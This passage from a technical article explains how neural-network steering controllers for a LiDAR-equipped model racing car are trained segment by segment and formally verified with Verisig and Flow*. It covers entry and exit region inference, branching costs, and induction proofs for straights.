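This set-up does not guarantee quick recovery. The car crosses the first 50 cm of a new segment in about two steps. If an exit detector misses the change in both, the next scans come from a part of the segment where it has no training examples labelled "exited". The exit detector for straights is also trained on some identical scans with opposite labels, because scans from the start of a 90-degree turn can match those from a straight. Ivanov and colleagues report that in simulation the predictor sometimes outputs the wrong segment while the car is far from the turn, but eventually changes to the correct one, and the appropriate network steers the rest of the turn.

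Some of these mistakes have no effect. Straights and 90-degree right turns share a steering network, so confusing one with the other leaves the command unchanged. Confusing a straight with a left turn does change the command, because the program then mirrors the scan. The verification tool must track all these possibilities along with the car's motion, which adds a good deal of computation to the proof.

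The predictor is also why left turns need their own proof. The steering commands for left and right turns are exact mirror images, so in the variant without LiDAR, where the controller always has the correct mode, the team verified only the right turns and relied on symmetry for the left ones. With LiDAR, the six predictor networks learned from samples and are not guaranteed to be symmetric, so mirroring a scan that produces "right" may not produce "left".

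Even if the predictor were symmetric, the entry region would prevent a mirrored right-turn proof from covering the required left turns. With LiDAR, the entry region for every segment is 75 to 83 cm from the left wall, slightly to the right of the middle. The mirrored proof would cover left turns that begin 67 to 75 cm from the left wall, on the other side of the middle.

### One network for a whole track

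The combined controller learned to drive one example track quickly and reliably, even counting the training steps for all the separate turns. Dividing the road makes verification possible, but having to fit the pieces together could have made training harder, so Ivanov and colleagues also trained single networks to drive the whole track. They tried 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer with LiDAR, and 32, 64 and 128 without it. They trained each version five times, and none of these networks completed a lap.

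The failures in the variant without LiDAR suggest that the sensor was not the main obstacle. Ivanov and colleagues point to the length of the task. A network that learns a whole lap at once can settle on a way of driving that earns decent rewards early and fails later, and small adjustments then lower its score before they raise it. The task is much shorter for a network that starts afresh at every turn.

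The authors acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward function might have produced a single controller that works. The combined controller also had advantages that the single networks lacked. A person had already divided the track into segments, and the mode predictor was trained before the comparison began, so the step count excludes its training. The combined controller also stores its previous prediction, whereas a single network of this type responds only to the current input. A fairer comparison would have given the single network some memory. The experiment supports the conclusion that, with small networks and modest effort, training by segment was much easier on this track. It does not show that a single network cannot learn the task.

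*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) found a similar advantage to dividing up a task in tests of a real robot arm on 13 tasks, each a sequence of two to five basic steps. A system that carried out one step at a time made more progress on average than a model fine-tuned on instructions for complete tasks. Fine-tuning helped mainly with familiar combinations of steps, while training each step from a broader range of starting states helped with new ones. Ivanov and colleagues instead kept the range of starting states narrow and trained the car to return to it. A broader range takes more training time, and for the car, the larger entry region would also have to be verified.

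### Training against the worst next segment

The 2021 reward reflects a human judgement that the middle of the lane is a good place to finish. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), some of whom were also on the 2021 team, object that handcrafting such rewards takes a lot of time and expertise. Their training algorithm determines which finishing states are good.

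They describe the problem as a game between two players. One steers the car. The other, the adversary, picks the next segment whenever the car completes one, and tries to keep the total reward as low as possible. The aim is a set of steering networks $\Pi$, one for each kind of segment, that maximizes

$$J(\Pi) = \inf_{\text{roads}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. The infimum means that only the score on the worst road counts. The reward itself is crude. At each step the car loses the square of its distance from the centre of the exit region, and it receives a fixed bonus when it completes the segment.

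What makes the segments fit together is the value that the algorithm assigns to a finishing state. Let $V(s, q)$ be the estimated future reward from state $s$ in segment $q$. If the car completes a segment in a state that becomes $s'$ in the coordinates of the next one, the algorithm gives that finish the value

$$\min_{q'} V(s', q')$$

Suppose a car can finish a turn either in the middle of the lane or, slightly sooner, near the wall. In this invented example, the estimates from the middle are 9 for a straight, 8 for a left turn and 8 for a right turn, while those from near the wall are 9, 8 and 2. The adversary would pick the segment with the lowest estimate, so finishing in the middle has a value of 8 and finishing near the wall has a value of only 2. The car therefore learns to finish in the middle, although the reward has no term for lane position.

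The adversary doesn't need a network, since it can pick the segment with the lowest estimate. During training it sometimes picks at random so that the car also trains on other sequences. The adversary can wait until the car arrives before choosing a segment, whereas a fixed road is laid out in advance. Jothimurugan and colleagues use this difference to prove that the networks do at least as well on the worst fixed road as in the game.

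Two algorithms, ROSAC and AROSAC, build on soft actor-critic, a method related to TD3 that also rewards variety in the actions to encourage exploration. ROSAC trains all the networks together on drives through many segments. AROSAC trains them in parallel and, between rounds, updates the value estimates and adds the states in which the car finished to the pool of starting states for training. The researchers prove that a simpler version of the method converges to the best solution if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The car has infinitely many of both, so the proof does not cover it and its results are only experimental.

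The experiment used the public F1/10 simulator and the same five kinds of segment. The networks had 128 neurons per layer, received all 1,081 LiDAR readings and set the throttle as well as the steering. The authors assumed that the controller can detect when it has completed a segment. They tested the networks on sequences of up to 25 segments, chosen at random or by a search program that looked for the hardest sequence, and averaged the results over five training runs. They plot success rates over the course of training. ROSAC did best, followed by AROSAC and then the four alternatives.

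Two of those alternatives help explain why. The first trained each network only to complete its segment, from a hand-chosen set of starting states. The second also trained from the states in which the car had actually finished other segments. Neither could drive long sequences of segments. The second result means that the car also had to learn to avoid finishing in states from which the next segment is hard, because training from those states was not enough.

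Jothimurugan and colleagues liken the first alternative to the 2021 method, but it lacks that method's reward for returning to the middle, so its failure is not evidence against the 2021 controllers. They also acknowledge in the 2023 study that handcrafted rewards of that kind generalize well.

Random sequences were almost as hard as those from the search program, probably because a random choice among so few kinds of segment soon produces a difficult combination. In a second environment, where a simulated robot moves through a series of rooms, the authors also tried picking the next room at random during training while keeping the worst-case value. The robot still learned good behaviour but needed more practice. Most of the benefit there seems to come from the worst-case value rather than from the adversary's choice of rooms.

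The 2023 study contains no safety proof. Its networks have more than 150,000 parameters each and would be far harder to verify than the 2021 networks. The 1,081 rays by themselves would be too many for the verification method. A high success rate over 25 segments is also a weaker result than safety on every road. However, the training approach does not depend on network size, so an engineer could apply it to a car with 21 rays and then attempt the proof.

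Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, automate a different part of the manual work. Their program, AutoSpec, takes a task that consists of stages, each with a start region, a goal region and a safe region. If the trained network for a stage succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec tries up to four changes:

1. It shrinks the goal region to the part that test drives reached, and cuts states that led to failure out of the safe region.
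2. It adds a waypoint between start and goal.
3. It removes starts from which the network failed.
4. It looks for another route to the goal.

AutoSpec keeps the first change to the task that raises the success rate enough, and then retrains. Any drive that satisfies the altered task provably satisfies the original one.

AutoSpec resembles what Ivanov and colleagues did by hand after a failed attempt, except that it adjusts the regions and leaves reward design to an existing algorithm. The success rates come from simulated drives, so the networks would still need verification. Applying AutoSpec to the racing car would take further work, because its stages form a graph without loops from a start to a final goal. On a road where any segment can follow any other, shrinking one entry region makes the task harder for all five kinds of segment, including the one whose region shrank.

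## Finding entry and exit regions that fit together

The composition theorem takes the entry and exit regions as given, so someone has to choose them first. There are five kinds of segment with two regions each, and each region needs a lower and upper bound for each of the car's four state variables. This makes 80 numbers to choose, and changing one usually forces changes in others. Ivanov and colleagues wrote a program that computes these numbers from simulated drives of the trained car.

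A wide entry region accepts a car that arrives off-centre or slightly crooked, but the engineer then has to prove the segment safe from all those states. Narrowing the region leaves less to prove, but the exit regions of all five kinds of segment must still fit inside it.

Suppose a controller halves the car's distance from the middle of the lane over one segment, and the verification tool's overapproximation adds 1 cm on each side. If the entry region reaches $w$ cm to either side of the middle, the computed exit region reaches $w/2 + 1$ cm. The exit region fits inside the next segment's entry region, which has the same width, only if $w/2 + 1 \le w$, so $w$ must be at least 2 cm. If the controller removes only a tenth of the distance, $w$ must be at least 10 cm. The width also has an upper limit, because the tool's error grows with the region and, at some width, the car can actually hit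 a wall.

### Growing boxes from simulated drives

Each region is a box with one interval for every state variable. Before the search, the engineer sets two limits for each box, a smaller box $L$ that it must contain and a larger box $U$ that it must stay within. The lower limits of the entry boxes include the car's starting states, and the upper limits of the exit boxes include only places where a segment ends. Any boxes between these limits therefore meet the start and end conditions.

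The program then alternates between testing and inference for a fixed number of rounds. In a test, it randomly picks one of the ten boxes and a state inside it. If the box is an entry box, the program simulates the car from that state until the segment ends. If the car comes too close to a wall, the program records the starting state as an unsafe example. If the car finishes outside the current exit box, the program records the start and finish as an implication example, which means that if the entry box contains the start, the exit box must contain the finish.

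When a test begins in an exit box, the program picks the next segment at random and converts the state to that segment's coordinates, without any driving. If the converted state lies outside the new segment's entry box, the original and converted states also become an implication example. The program doesn't record tests that end where they should.

Inference looks for boxes that agree with every example so far. For each box $b_\alpha$, it requires

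$$L_\alpha \subseteq b_\alpha \subseteq U_\alpha$$

$$x \notin b_\alpha \ \text{ for every unsafe example } x \text{ of that box}$$

$$x \in b_\alpha \ \Rightarrow\ x' \in b_\beta \ \text{ for every implication from } x \text{ in box } \alpha \text{ to } x' \text{ in box } \beta$$

The program starts every box at its lower limit and goes through the implications. If an implication's start lies inside its box but its finish lies outside the other box, the program adds the finish to the points that the other box must contain. It then redraws that box as the smallest one containing its lower limit and all its required points, which only requires finding the minimum and maximum in each coordinate. The larger box may now contain the starts of other implications, so the program repeats the process until a full pass changes nothing. If a box ever contains one of its unsafe examples or extends beyond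 its upper limit, the program reports failure.

### Three drives worked by hand

Suppose the distance from the left wall is the only coordinate and there is only one kind of segment, so each segment leads into another of the same kind. A single box can then serve as both entry and exit region. The car starts between 0.75 and 0.80 m from the left wall, so the box must contain at least this interval. One informative drive per round gives the following sequence.

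| Round | Start of the drive | End of the drive | Box after inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 m | 0.81 m | 0.75 to 0.81 m |
| 2 | 0.81 m | 0.82 m | 0.75 to 0.82 m |
| 3 | 0.82 m | 0.80 m | 0.75 to 0.82 m |

Tests start only inside the current box, so the second drive, which starts at 0.81 m, could not have been run before the first drive widened the box. The third drive ends inside the box, so the box settles at 0.75 to 0.82 m.

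Suppose a further test shows that the car crashes from 0.815 m. The program starts again from 0.75 to 0.80 m with all the examples. The drive from 0.76 m forces it to include 0.81 m, and the drive from 0.81 m forces it to include 0.82 m. An interval that contains both 0.75 and 0.82 also contains 0.815, so the program reports failure. Trimming the top of the interval to 0.814 m would not help, since the car arrives at 0.82 m.

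If the engineer can arrange for the car to start between 0.77 and 0.80 m, the same examples no longer cause a failure. The drive from 0.76 m starts outside this box, so it is irrelevant and the box does not have to grow. The box is consistent with everything recorded so far, although the next round of tests may still rule it out.

### A failure settles more than a success

Ivanov and colleagues prove that inference always stops and that it returns the smallest boxes that agree with the examples, if any exist. "Smallest" means that each box lies inside the corresponding box of every other solution.

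Each box starts as its lower limit, which every solution must contain. If an implication starts inside the current box, it also starts inside the corresponding box of every solution, so every solution must contain its finish. Redrawing the smallest box to include that finish therefore keeps it within the corresponding box of every solution. Each pass that changes a box permanently satisfies at least one more implication, so the number of such passes cannot exceed the number of implications.

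If the smallest possible box contains an unsafe start, so does every larger one. A failure therefore means that, barring numerical error in the simulation, no choice of boxes within these limits will work for this controller, so more testing is pointless.

A success is much weaker evidence, because the boxes have been checked only against the drives that the program simulated. If one thousandth of an entry box leads to a crash, a thousand random starts miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The boxes are only candidates until the verification tool has covered every state in them.

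The regions must also allow for the tool's overapproximation, and the smallest boxes leave no room for it. Ivanov and colleagues used slightly larger regions in their proofs than the program had computed. Enlarging the entry region can make a proof easier. With the invented controller, when $w$ grows by 1 cm, the exit region that the tool computes grows by only half a centimetre as long as the error stays the same, which leaves an extra half centimetre of slack.

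### Implications in program verification

The use of implications comes from the search for loop invariants, statements that hold before every pass through a program loop. Garg, Löding and colleagues introduced it in *ICE* (2014), short for implications, counterexamples and examples. In their framework, a learner proposes an invariant and a teacher, usually an automatic theorem prover, checks it and returns a reason if it fails. In earlier methods, the reason could only be a state that the invariant must include or one that it must exclude.

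One of their test programs shows why two kinds are not enough. The program goes through 100 memory cells with a counter $i$ and sets a flag $j$ to 1 when it finds a cell that contains a 1. One such cell is at position $p$, between 25 and 74. Suppose the learner proposes "if $i$ is above 50, then $j$ is 1", which can agree with all the sample states so far. With $p = 25$, the state $i = 50$, $j = 0$ satisfies the proposal, but one more pass through the loop can lead to $i = 51$, $j = 0$, which doesn't. An invariant that includes the first state must also include the second, but the teacher can't determine whether it should include both or exclude the first. Earlier methods chose arbitrarily, which could steer the learner away from a correct invariant. Garg and colleagues have the teacher give the pair to the learner and let the learner choose. The correct invariant, "if $i$ is above $p$, then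 $j$ is 1", excludes the first state.

*LimICE* (2026), which adds a large language model to the search for loop invariants, still uses the same three kinds of counterexample.

When the racing car ends a drive outside a region, the engineer has the same choice and can either remove the start from the entry region or add the finish to the exit region. A program that uses smallest boxes always adds the finish, because a start is in the box only if every solution contains it. Garg and colleagues describe this procedure in general form and note its weaknesses. It uses counterexamples only as a final check, and its cycle of testing and inference may never converge.

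A variation on the hand-worked example shows how that can happen. Suppose the car always finishes halfway between its starting position and 0.84 m. If it starts at 0.80 m, it finishes successive rounds at 0.82 m, 0.83 m, 0.835 m, and so on. The upper edge of the box approaches 0.84 m but does not reach it in any finite number of rounds, although a box that ends at exactly 0.84 m would work at once. The theorem about inference does not rule this out, because it concerns a fixed list of examples and each round adds new ones. Ivanov and colleagues stop after a set number of rounds. Another remedy, widening, extends the box beyond the data after some rounds, and the slightly larger regions in the car's proofs have much the same effect. But widening can extend the box into unsafe states, and a procedure that only grows boxes cannot then shrink it.

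Proposals for the car are also harder to check than those for most programs. A theorem prover can check a proposed loop invariant quickly and conclusively, so the search can use it in every round. Verifying one proposal for the car takes far longer, so the search relies on simulation and the verifier runs only at the end. If the verifier's result is inconclusive, it may not produce a concrete crash or exit to add to the examples, and a person has to decide what to try next.

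### The regions for the racing car

For the car with LiDAR, the program computed this entry region:

| State variable | Interval |
|---|---|
| Distance from the left wall | 0.75 to 0.83 m |
| Distance past the starting line | 0 to 0.24 m |
| Heading, relative to straight ahead | 0.0042 rad to the right to 0.002 rad to the left |
| Speed | exactly 2.4 m/s |

All five kinds of segment share this entry region because each can follow any of the others. The segment with the most scattered exits therefore determines the region's width.

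The region covers only 8 cm of the track's 1.5 m width, about 5%, and its headings span 0.0062 radians, roughly a third of a degree. In the earlier case study, Ivanov and colleagues let the car start anywhere in a 20 cm range. The region is also restricted to a fixed speed of 2.4 m/s. In the model, a car starting from rest approaches that speed but never reaches it, so a standing start would need a separate proof.

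For the controller that receives the car's true position and heading instead of a scan, the entry region extends from 0.6 to 0.9 m from the left wall, with headings within 0.005 radians of straight ahead. The region is 30 cm wide, or 20% of the track's width. Ivanov and colleagues also used this region in the proof, so it should be compared with the slightly enlarged LiDAR region. They do not state the enlarged region's width, but they cut it into strips 0.5 cm wide and needed 20 of them when they ignored its length, which implies a width of 10 cm. The region for the controller with true-state information is therefore about three times as wide.

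The program looks for the smallest boxes that fit, so these widths depend on the chosen starting states and on how widely the exits scatter. They don't measure how much each controller can handle, since a car that steered back to exactly the same line every time would also get a narrow region. The LiDAR car may well drive safely from 0.6 m, but the theorem does not cover that start.

### Why control ten times a second lengthens the region

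In the theorem, the switch to a new segment happens the instant the car crosses the line. A real controller runs only at fixed intervals, here every tenth of a second, so the car usually crosses the line between two commands. If the car is 1 cm short of the line at one command and travels 24 cm before the next, it is already 23 cm into the new segment when the mode predictor can first react to the new surroundings.

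At the first command after the crossing, the car can therefore be anywhere from 0 to $2.4 \times 0.1 = 0.24$ m past the line. Ivanov and colleagues say the entry region must be enlarged by 0.25 m. Otherwise it would have no length, since every car would enter at exactly 0 m.

Steering can correct a car's sideways position but cannot remove this spread. A car that enters 20 cm behind another stays about 20 cm behind it, because the controller does not set the throttle. In a turn, the two cars approach the corner 20 cm apart and receive different scans at each command, and the proof has to cover every position between them. This raises the number of verification instances per turn from 20 to 1,000. The spread does not accumulate from one segment to the next, because each car is at most 24 cm past the next line at its first command there.

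Running the controller twenty times a second would halve the extra length to 12 cm. But the verification tool would then have to follow twice as many commands through each segment, so the proof might not be easier.

### Checking one join with the published numbers

The published exit region for the 90-degree right turn is

$$x \in [8,\ 8.24], \qquad y \in [5.67,\ 5.75], \qquad \theta \in [-0.0042,\ 0.002], \qquad v = 2.4$$

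These are coordinates of the turn, measured from its own left wall and starting line. By this point the car is travelling in the $x$ direction, and the wall that used to be ahead of it is on its left. The next segment measures distance along the road from the line at $x = 8$ and distance across the road from that wall. If the wall is at $y = 6.5$, the change of coordinates is a quarter turn followed by a shift:

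$$x' = 6.5 - y, \qquad y' = x - 8, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad v' = v$$

The $x$ interval becomes 0 to 0.24 m along the new road, and the $y$ interval becomes 0.75 to 0.83 m from the left wall. The ends of the $y$ interval swap because larger $y$ values are closer to the wall. Adding $\pi/2$ to the headings gives the same range around straight ahead. The result is the entry region, so every state in this exit region satisfies the joining condition, whichever segment comes next.

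The 6.5 m position of the wall is inferred from the published boxes by choosing the value that lines them up. Their agreement in distance from the left wall therefore partly results from this choice, but their agreement in length, width, heading and speed does not depend on it.

Because the boxes match exactly, this is the largest exit region that the joining condition permits. A larger region makes the driving proof easier, since the proof only has to show that the car finishes somewhere inside it.

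A quarter turn maps an upright box to another upright box, so the check only requires comparing the ends of intervals. With a 120-degree turn, a region that lines up with the road at the exit is tilted in the coordinates at the entrance. Drawing an upright box around it would increase its area on the ground almost two and a half times, and the enlarged region would no longer fit the next entry region.

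Ivanov and colleagues therefore describe the check for convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces and no dents, and which may be tilted. Every change of coordinates between segments has the form $s' = As + b$, where the matrix $A$ rotates the state and the vector $b$ shifts it, so an exit polytope becomes another polytope. An entry polytope is defined by linear inequalities, such as "the distance from the left wall is at most 0.83 m". If all the corners of the converted exit polytope satisfy these inequalities, every point in it does too, because each point is a weighted average of the corners.

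Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, can do this check without listing the corners. For each inequality, it finds the largest value of the left side over the converted exit polytope. The exit fits if none of these values exceeds its limit.

### What to change when no boxes fit

After a failure, Ivanov and colleagues retrain with a different reward, choose different initial regions, or do both. The examples can help with this choice. If the car crashes from one of its required starting states, the engineer can train the controller to handle that state or, if the application allows it, remove the state from the starting set. If each drive in a chain finishes further from the middle, the reward may not encourage the controller strongly enough to steer back. The team adjusted the reward repeatedly.

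After retraining, the program has to collect new examples from simulated drives, because the old ones record what the previous networks did. Examples that begin in an exit box remain valid, since they only convert coordinates from one segment to the next. If the new boxes extend beyond the region where the networks' training runs started, it may also be worth training again from the larger region, so that the proof does not depend on behaviour in unfamiliar states.

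Another option is to allow more complicated shapes than boxes. The failure in the hand-worked example came from a single unsafe start at 0.815 m, and a region with a small gap around that point would have agreed with all the examples. Garg, Neider and colleagues learn invariants as decision trees in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*. A decision tree can describe several separate boxes through a series of yes-or-no questions. But with such shapes, the learner again has to choose whether to exclude the start or include the finish of each implication, which smallest boxes avoid, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of implications. It would also be odd to rely on a gap of a few millimetres for a car, and training the network to drive safely from 0.815 m is probably the better repair.

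## Proving that each segment is driven safely

To prove the driving condition for the candidate regions, Ivanov and colleagues had to cover every state in each entry region in a calculation that combined the trained networks, the LiDAR and the car's motion. They used Verisig, a verification tool Ivanov had developed earlier with another group of colleagues. Verisig translates the neural networks into differential equations and passes the closed loop to Flow\*, an older program that computes reachable sets.

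### Rewriting the network as differential equations

Flow\* handles systems that move smoothly and occasionally switch modes. The car moves this way, but its neural network is a long formula that a computer evaluates in one go. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019), which covers a yearly comparison of verification tools, explains how Verisig puts the network into a form that Flow\* can handle. Verisig uses the fact that tanh, the S-shaped function inside the car's networks, solves a quadratic differential equation.

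Each neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights and applies tanh to the sum, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Call the sum $w$, and let a quantity $g$ start at 0 and change according to

$$\frac{dg}{d\tau} = w\,(1 - g^2)$$

The solution is $g(\tau) = \tanh(w\tau)$, so after one unit of the artificial time $\tau$, $g$ equals the neuron's output $\tanh(w)$. If $w$ is 0.5, $g$ rises from 0 to 0.46. If $w$ is known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.6, Flow\* can compute the range of $g$ at $\tau = 1$, here 0.46 to 0.54, the same way it computes a range of positions for the car.

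A layer of 64 neurons becomes one mode with 64 of these equations, and the next layer starts from their results. The car stands still during this artificial time. When the last layer has finished, the system switches back to the car's own equations and holds the new steering angle for a tenth of a second before the next scan goes into the network.

The translated network computes exactly the same function as the original, so the only error comes from Flow\*'s computation of reachable sets. The translation requires a smooth function such as tanh or the closely related sigmoid. All the car's networks use tanh because the translation does not work for ReLU, a very common alternative that outputs 0 for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones.

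### How Taylor models limit the error

Flow\* describes a reachable set with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial preserves the relationships between the state variables, which a box loses.

Suppose $p$ is the car's distance to the right of the middle in metres, and $\psi$ is the angle in radians by which it points to the right of straight ahead. A car that holds its heading for a tenth of a second at 2.4 m/s moves $0.24 \sin\psi$ sideways. For angles up to 0.025, replacing $\sin\psi$ with $\psi$ changes this by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so a valid Taylor model for the new position is

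$$p' = p + 0.24\,\psi + [-10^{-6},\ 10^{-6}]$$

Suppose the cars in the set start up to 5 cm from the middle, and the controller has already turned each one back in proportion to its distance, so that $\psi = -0.5\,p$. The polynomial becomes $p - 0.12\,p = 0.88\,p$, and the set shrinks to 4.4 cm on either side. A box bounds $p$ and $\psi$ separately, with $p$ within 5 cm of zero and $\psi$ within 0.025 of zero. It therefore includes a car at the right edge that is pointing further right, and the computed set grows to 5.6 cm on either side, although every real car has moved towards the middle.

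Taylor models still lose precision over a long drive. The exact polynomial would soon have too many terms, so the program drops the smaller ones and widens the interval to account for them. The interval doesn't show which starting state an error belongs to, so it grows much as a box does.

### Turning arrival into a safety check

The driving condition requires the car to reach the exit region, but Verisig can only check that the closed loop never enters a forbidden state. Ivanov and colleagues therefore set a time limit $T_{\max}$ for each segment and treat a late arrival as a violation.

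The tool then has to show that the car never comes within 0.15 m of a wall, never crosses the end of the segment outside the exit region, and is never still in the segment when the time limit expires. If this holds for every starting state, the car always reaches the exit region safely. The original condition allowed any finite time, so the time limit makes it slightly stricter, but this hardly matters for a car with a constant throttle. According to the published coordinates, the drive through the 90-degree turn is about 12 m long, which takes about five seconds and fifty steering commands.

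### Why one run divides into branches

The formula for a LiDAR reading depends on which wall the ray hits. A ray from a single position hits only one wall, but when the tool considers a set of positions, a ray that points close to a corner may hit one wall from some positions and another wall from the rest. Each possibility becomes a separate mode, and the verification run splits into two branches, both of which the tool must follow to the end of the segment.

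The two branches can differ a lot. At the inner corner of a turn, a ray that just hits the near wall might give a reading of 2 m, while one that just misses it continues down the new corridor and might give 5 m. The network then receives very different inputs and may give different commands.

A rough calculation shows how often this happens. Seen from 2 m away, a 5 mm range of positions shifts the direction of a corner by about 0.14 degrees, and the entry region's range of headings adds about 0.36 degrees, making a band half a degree wide. The rays are 11.5 degrees apart, so a ray has about a 1 in 23 chance of falling inside the band at any one command. If the set has grown to 10 cm, the band is over 3 degrees wide and the chance is more than 1 in 4. A wider set therefore produces more branches as well as more error in each.

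The mode predictor also adds branches, because its networks choose between distinct outputs. If the exit detector outputs 0 for some scans in the set and 1 for others, the tool has to follow the car both with the old prediction and with whatever the new-mode network outputs. After three two-way splits, one run can have eight branches. Ivanov and colleagues note that the number can grow exponentially.

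The standard remedy is to cut the entry region into small pieces and run the tool on each one separately, as its own verification instance. Smaller pieces keep the sets smaller and make fewer rays ambiguous, and a machine with many cores can run many instances at once.

### Where verification stopped in the earlier case study

Before the compositional method, Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig's limits on a car driving through a single hallway turn for seven seconds. They trained sixteen networks with two algorithms, TD3 and its predecessor DDPG. Verisig was the only available tool in which they could express the LiDAR model.

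| Training algorithm | Neurons per layer | LiDAR rays | Networks trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 3 | 2 verified |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 3 | none verified |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 | 3 verified |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 | 2 verified |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 | 98 of 100 pieces finished |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 1 | not verified |
| TD3 | 64 | 61 | 1 | not verified |
| TD3 | 128 | 61 | 1 | not verified |

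The team first cut the 20 cm starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, then tried 0.2 cm and 0.1 cm if the proof failed. They gave up on a network after ten hours on the smallest pieces. One of the TD3 networks with 21 rays counts as unverified only because the verification software crashed. With 41 rays, compared with 1,081 in a full scan, even the best result left part of the starting range unverified, because the proofs for two pieces were still running after 24 hours.

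With 21 rays, proof time did not consistently rise with network size. The quickest proof was for a TD3 network with 128 neurons per layer, at 3,760 seconds per piece. The three TD3 networks with 64 neurons per layer took between 4,731 and 8,641 seconds per piece, mainly because their runs had more branches. The two DDPG networks that passed took about 4,100 seconds per piece but needed 0.2 cm pieces, so each complete proof took roughly 115 hours of computing. The quickest TD3 network used 40 wider pieces and took 42 hours.

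Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply a network reacts to small changes in its input. In simulation, two of the DDPG networks drove very different paths from almost the same starting position, and these networks also crashed in tests with the real car. A large network that responds smoothly can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. The evidence is limited to three networks of each type, but it shows that the number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

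Only about a tenth of the computing time went on the networks, while most of it went on the car and the sensor. Shortening the drive therefore seemed likely to help more than analysing the networks faster. At the end of the case study, Ivanov and colleagues suggested using the structure of the environment to do this.

### What the segment proofs cost

The compositional study used the same type of machine, with 80 cores running at 1.2 GHz. Its verification times are averages over all instances for a segment. The rows marked "at the line" are based on the assumption that the controller issues its first command exactly when the car enters the segment.

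| Segment | Instances | Branches per instance | Hours per instance | Of these, hours on the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 | 0.31 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 | 0.35 |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 | 0.58 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 | 0.53 |
| 90-degree right, at the line | 20 | 2.30 | 2.18 | 0.11 |
| 90-degree left, at the line | 20 | 1.95 | 2.38 | 0.11 |
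| 120-degree right, at the line | 20 | 3.45 | 2.97 | 0.15 |
| 120-degree left, at the line | 20 | 2.15 | 2.87 | 0.13 |
| Straight, initial part | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Proving the four full turns safe took a total of about 36,500 hours of computing. Flow\* runs each instance on one core, so the work would take 19 days on 80 cores running continuously, or more than four years on a single core. This total covers only the successful proof. The team does not report the computing time for its earlier, failed attempts.

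The number of branches accounts for most of the variation in verification time. In every turn, a branch takes 0.7 to 1.3 hours on average. The sharp turns have more branches because they enclose a larger open space, where rays can reach more walls. They also require harder steering, and Ivanov and colleagues found that the network then reacts more strongly to small changes in the scan, which widens the computed set. A few instances had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

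Analysing the networks takes about 5% of the 19 days, so even a method that did it instantly would save less than a day. Tighter bounds on the networks' outputs could still help indirectly, since a narrower range of steering commands keeps the car's set of possible states smaller and leaves fewer rays ambiguous.

Proving safety takes far more computing when the car is controlled at fixed intervals. For the 90-degree right turn, the idealised proof takes 20 instances of 2.18 hours each, or 44 hours in total. Allowing the car to be anywhere in the first 25 cm of the segment at its first command takes 1,000 instances of 5.80 hours each, or 5,800 hours, which is 133 times as much computing. There are 50 times as many instances because the team also cuts the region every 5 mm along the road. Each instance takes 2.7 times as long because a 5 mm square contains more possible states than a line 5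 mm wide.

For the controller that receives the car's true position and heading, the same turn, including the extra length, required only 24 instances, averaging 258 seconds each. Verifying the whole turn takes 1.7 hours, about 1/3,400 of the time needed with LiDAR, although the entry region is three times as wide. Each piece measures 5 by 6 cm, 120 times the area of a LiDAR piece.

This comparison changes several things at once, since the true-state controller also has smaller networks and always has the correct mode. But direct computation on the networks is too small a part of the LiDAR total to explain the gap. Most of the computation must come from the sensor and the mode predictor, through the branches they create and the small pieces needed to limit that branching.

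### Straights of any length

The tool can follow the car through a whole turn because a turn has a fixed size. But a straight can be 10 m or 10 km long, and no single run can cover both. Ivanov and colleagues therefore use induction, proving a starting case and a repeating step.

Finding an invariant range of positions and headings, the obvious plan, is hard even for a car that drives well. In the paper's example, a car is 0.85 m from the left wall and points 0.005 radians to the right. If the range ends at 0.85 m, the car leaves it as soon as it moves. At 2.4 m/s it drifts only about a millimetre before the next command, and the controller eventually steers it back, but the car must stay within an invariant range at every step, so even this drift disqualifies the range.

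The authors instead use a recurrent set, to which the car keeps returning. Let $P$ be the combinations of sideways position, heading and speed that the exit region allows, and let $R$ be a smaller set inside $P$. The tool proves two statements:

1. From every state in the entry region, the car safely reaches $R$ within the time $\ell_{\min}/v_{\max}$, where $\ell_{\min}$ is the minimum length of a straight and $v_{\max}$ is the car's top speed.
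2. From every state in $R$, the car returns to $R$ at least a distance $\varepsilon$ further down the road, and it stays inside $P$ the whole time.

Within the time limit of the first statement, the car cannot cover more than $\ell_{\min}$, even at top speed. Requiring the straight to be at least this long therefore prevents the car from reaching the end too early. After that, the second statement applies repeatedly until the car crosses the line at the end of the straight. At that point the car may be outside $R$, but it is inside $P$, which is all the exit region requires. The distance $\varepsilon$ ensures that the car gets there after a finite number of repetitions.

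Suppose, with invented numbers, that $R$ runs from 0.78 to 0.82 m from the left wall and $P$ from 0.75 to 0.85 m. A car that starts at 0.82 m drifts out to 0.83 m and is back in $R$, at 0.81 m, after six commands, or 1.44 m of road. A 100 m straight contains about 70 such cycles. The car could leave the straight mid-cycle, at 0.83 m, and the next segment's proof would still cover that position.

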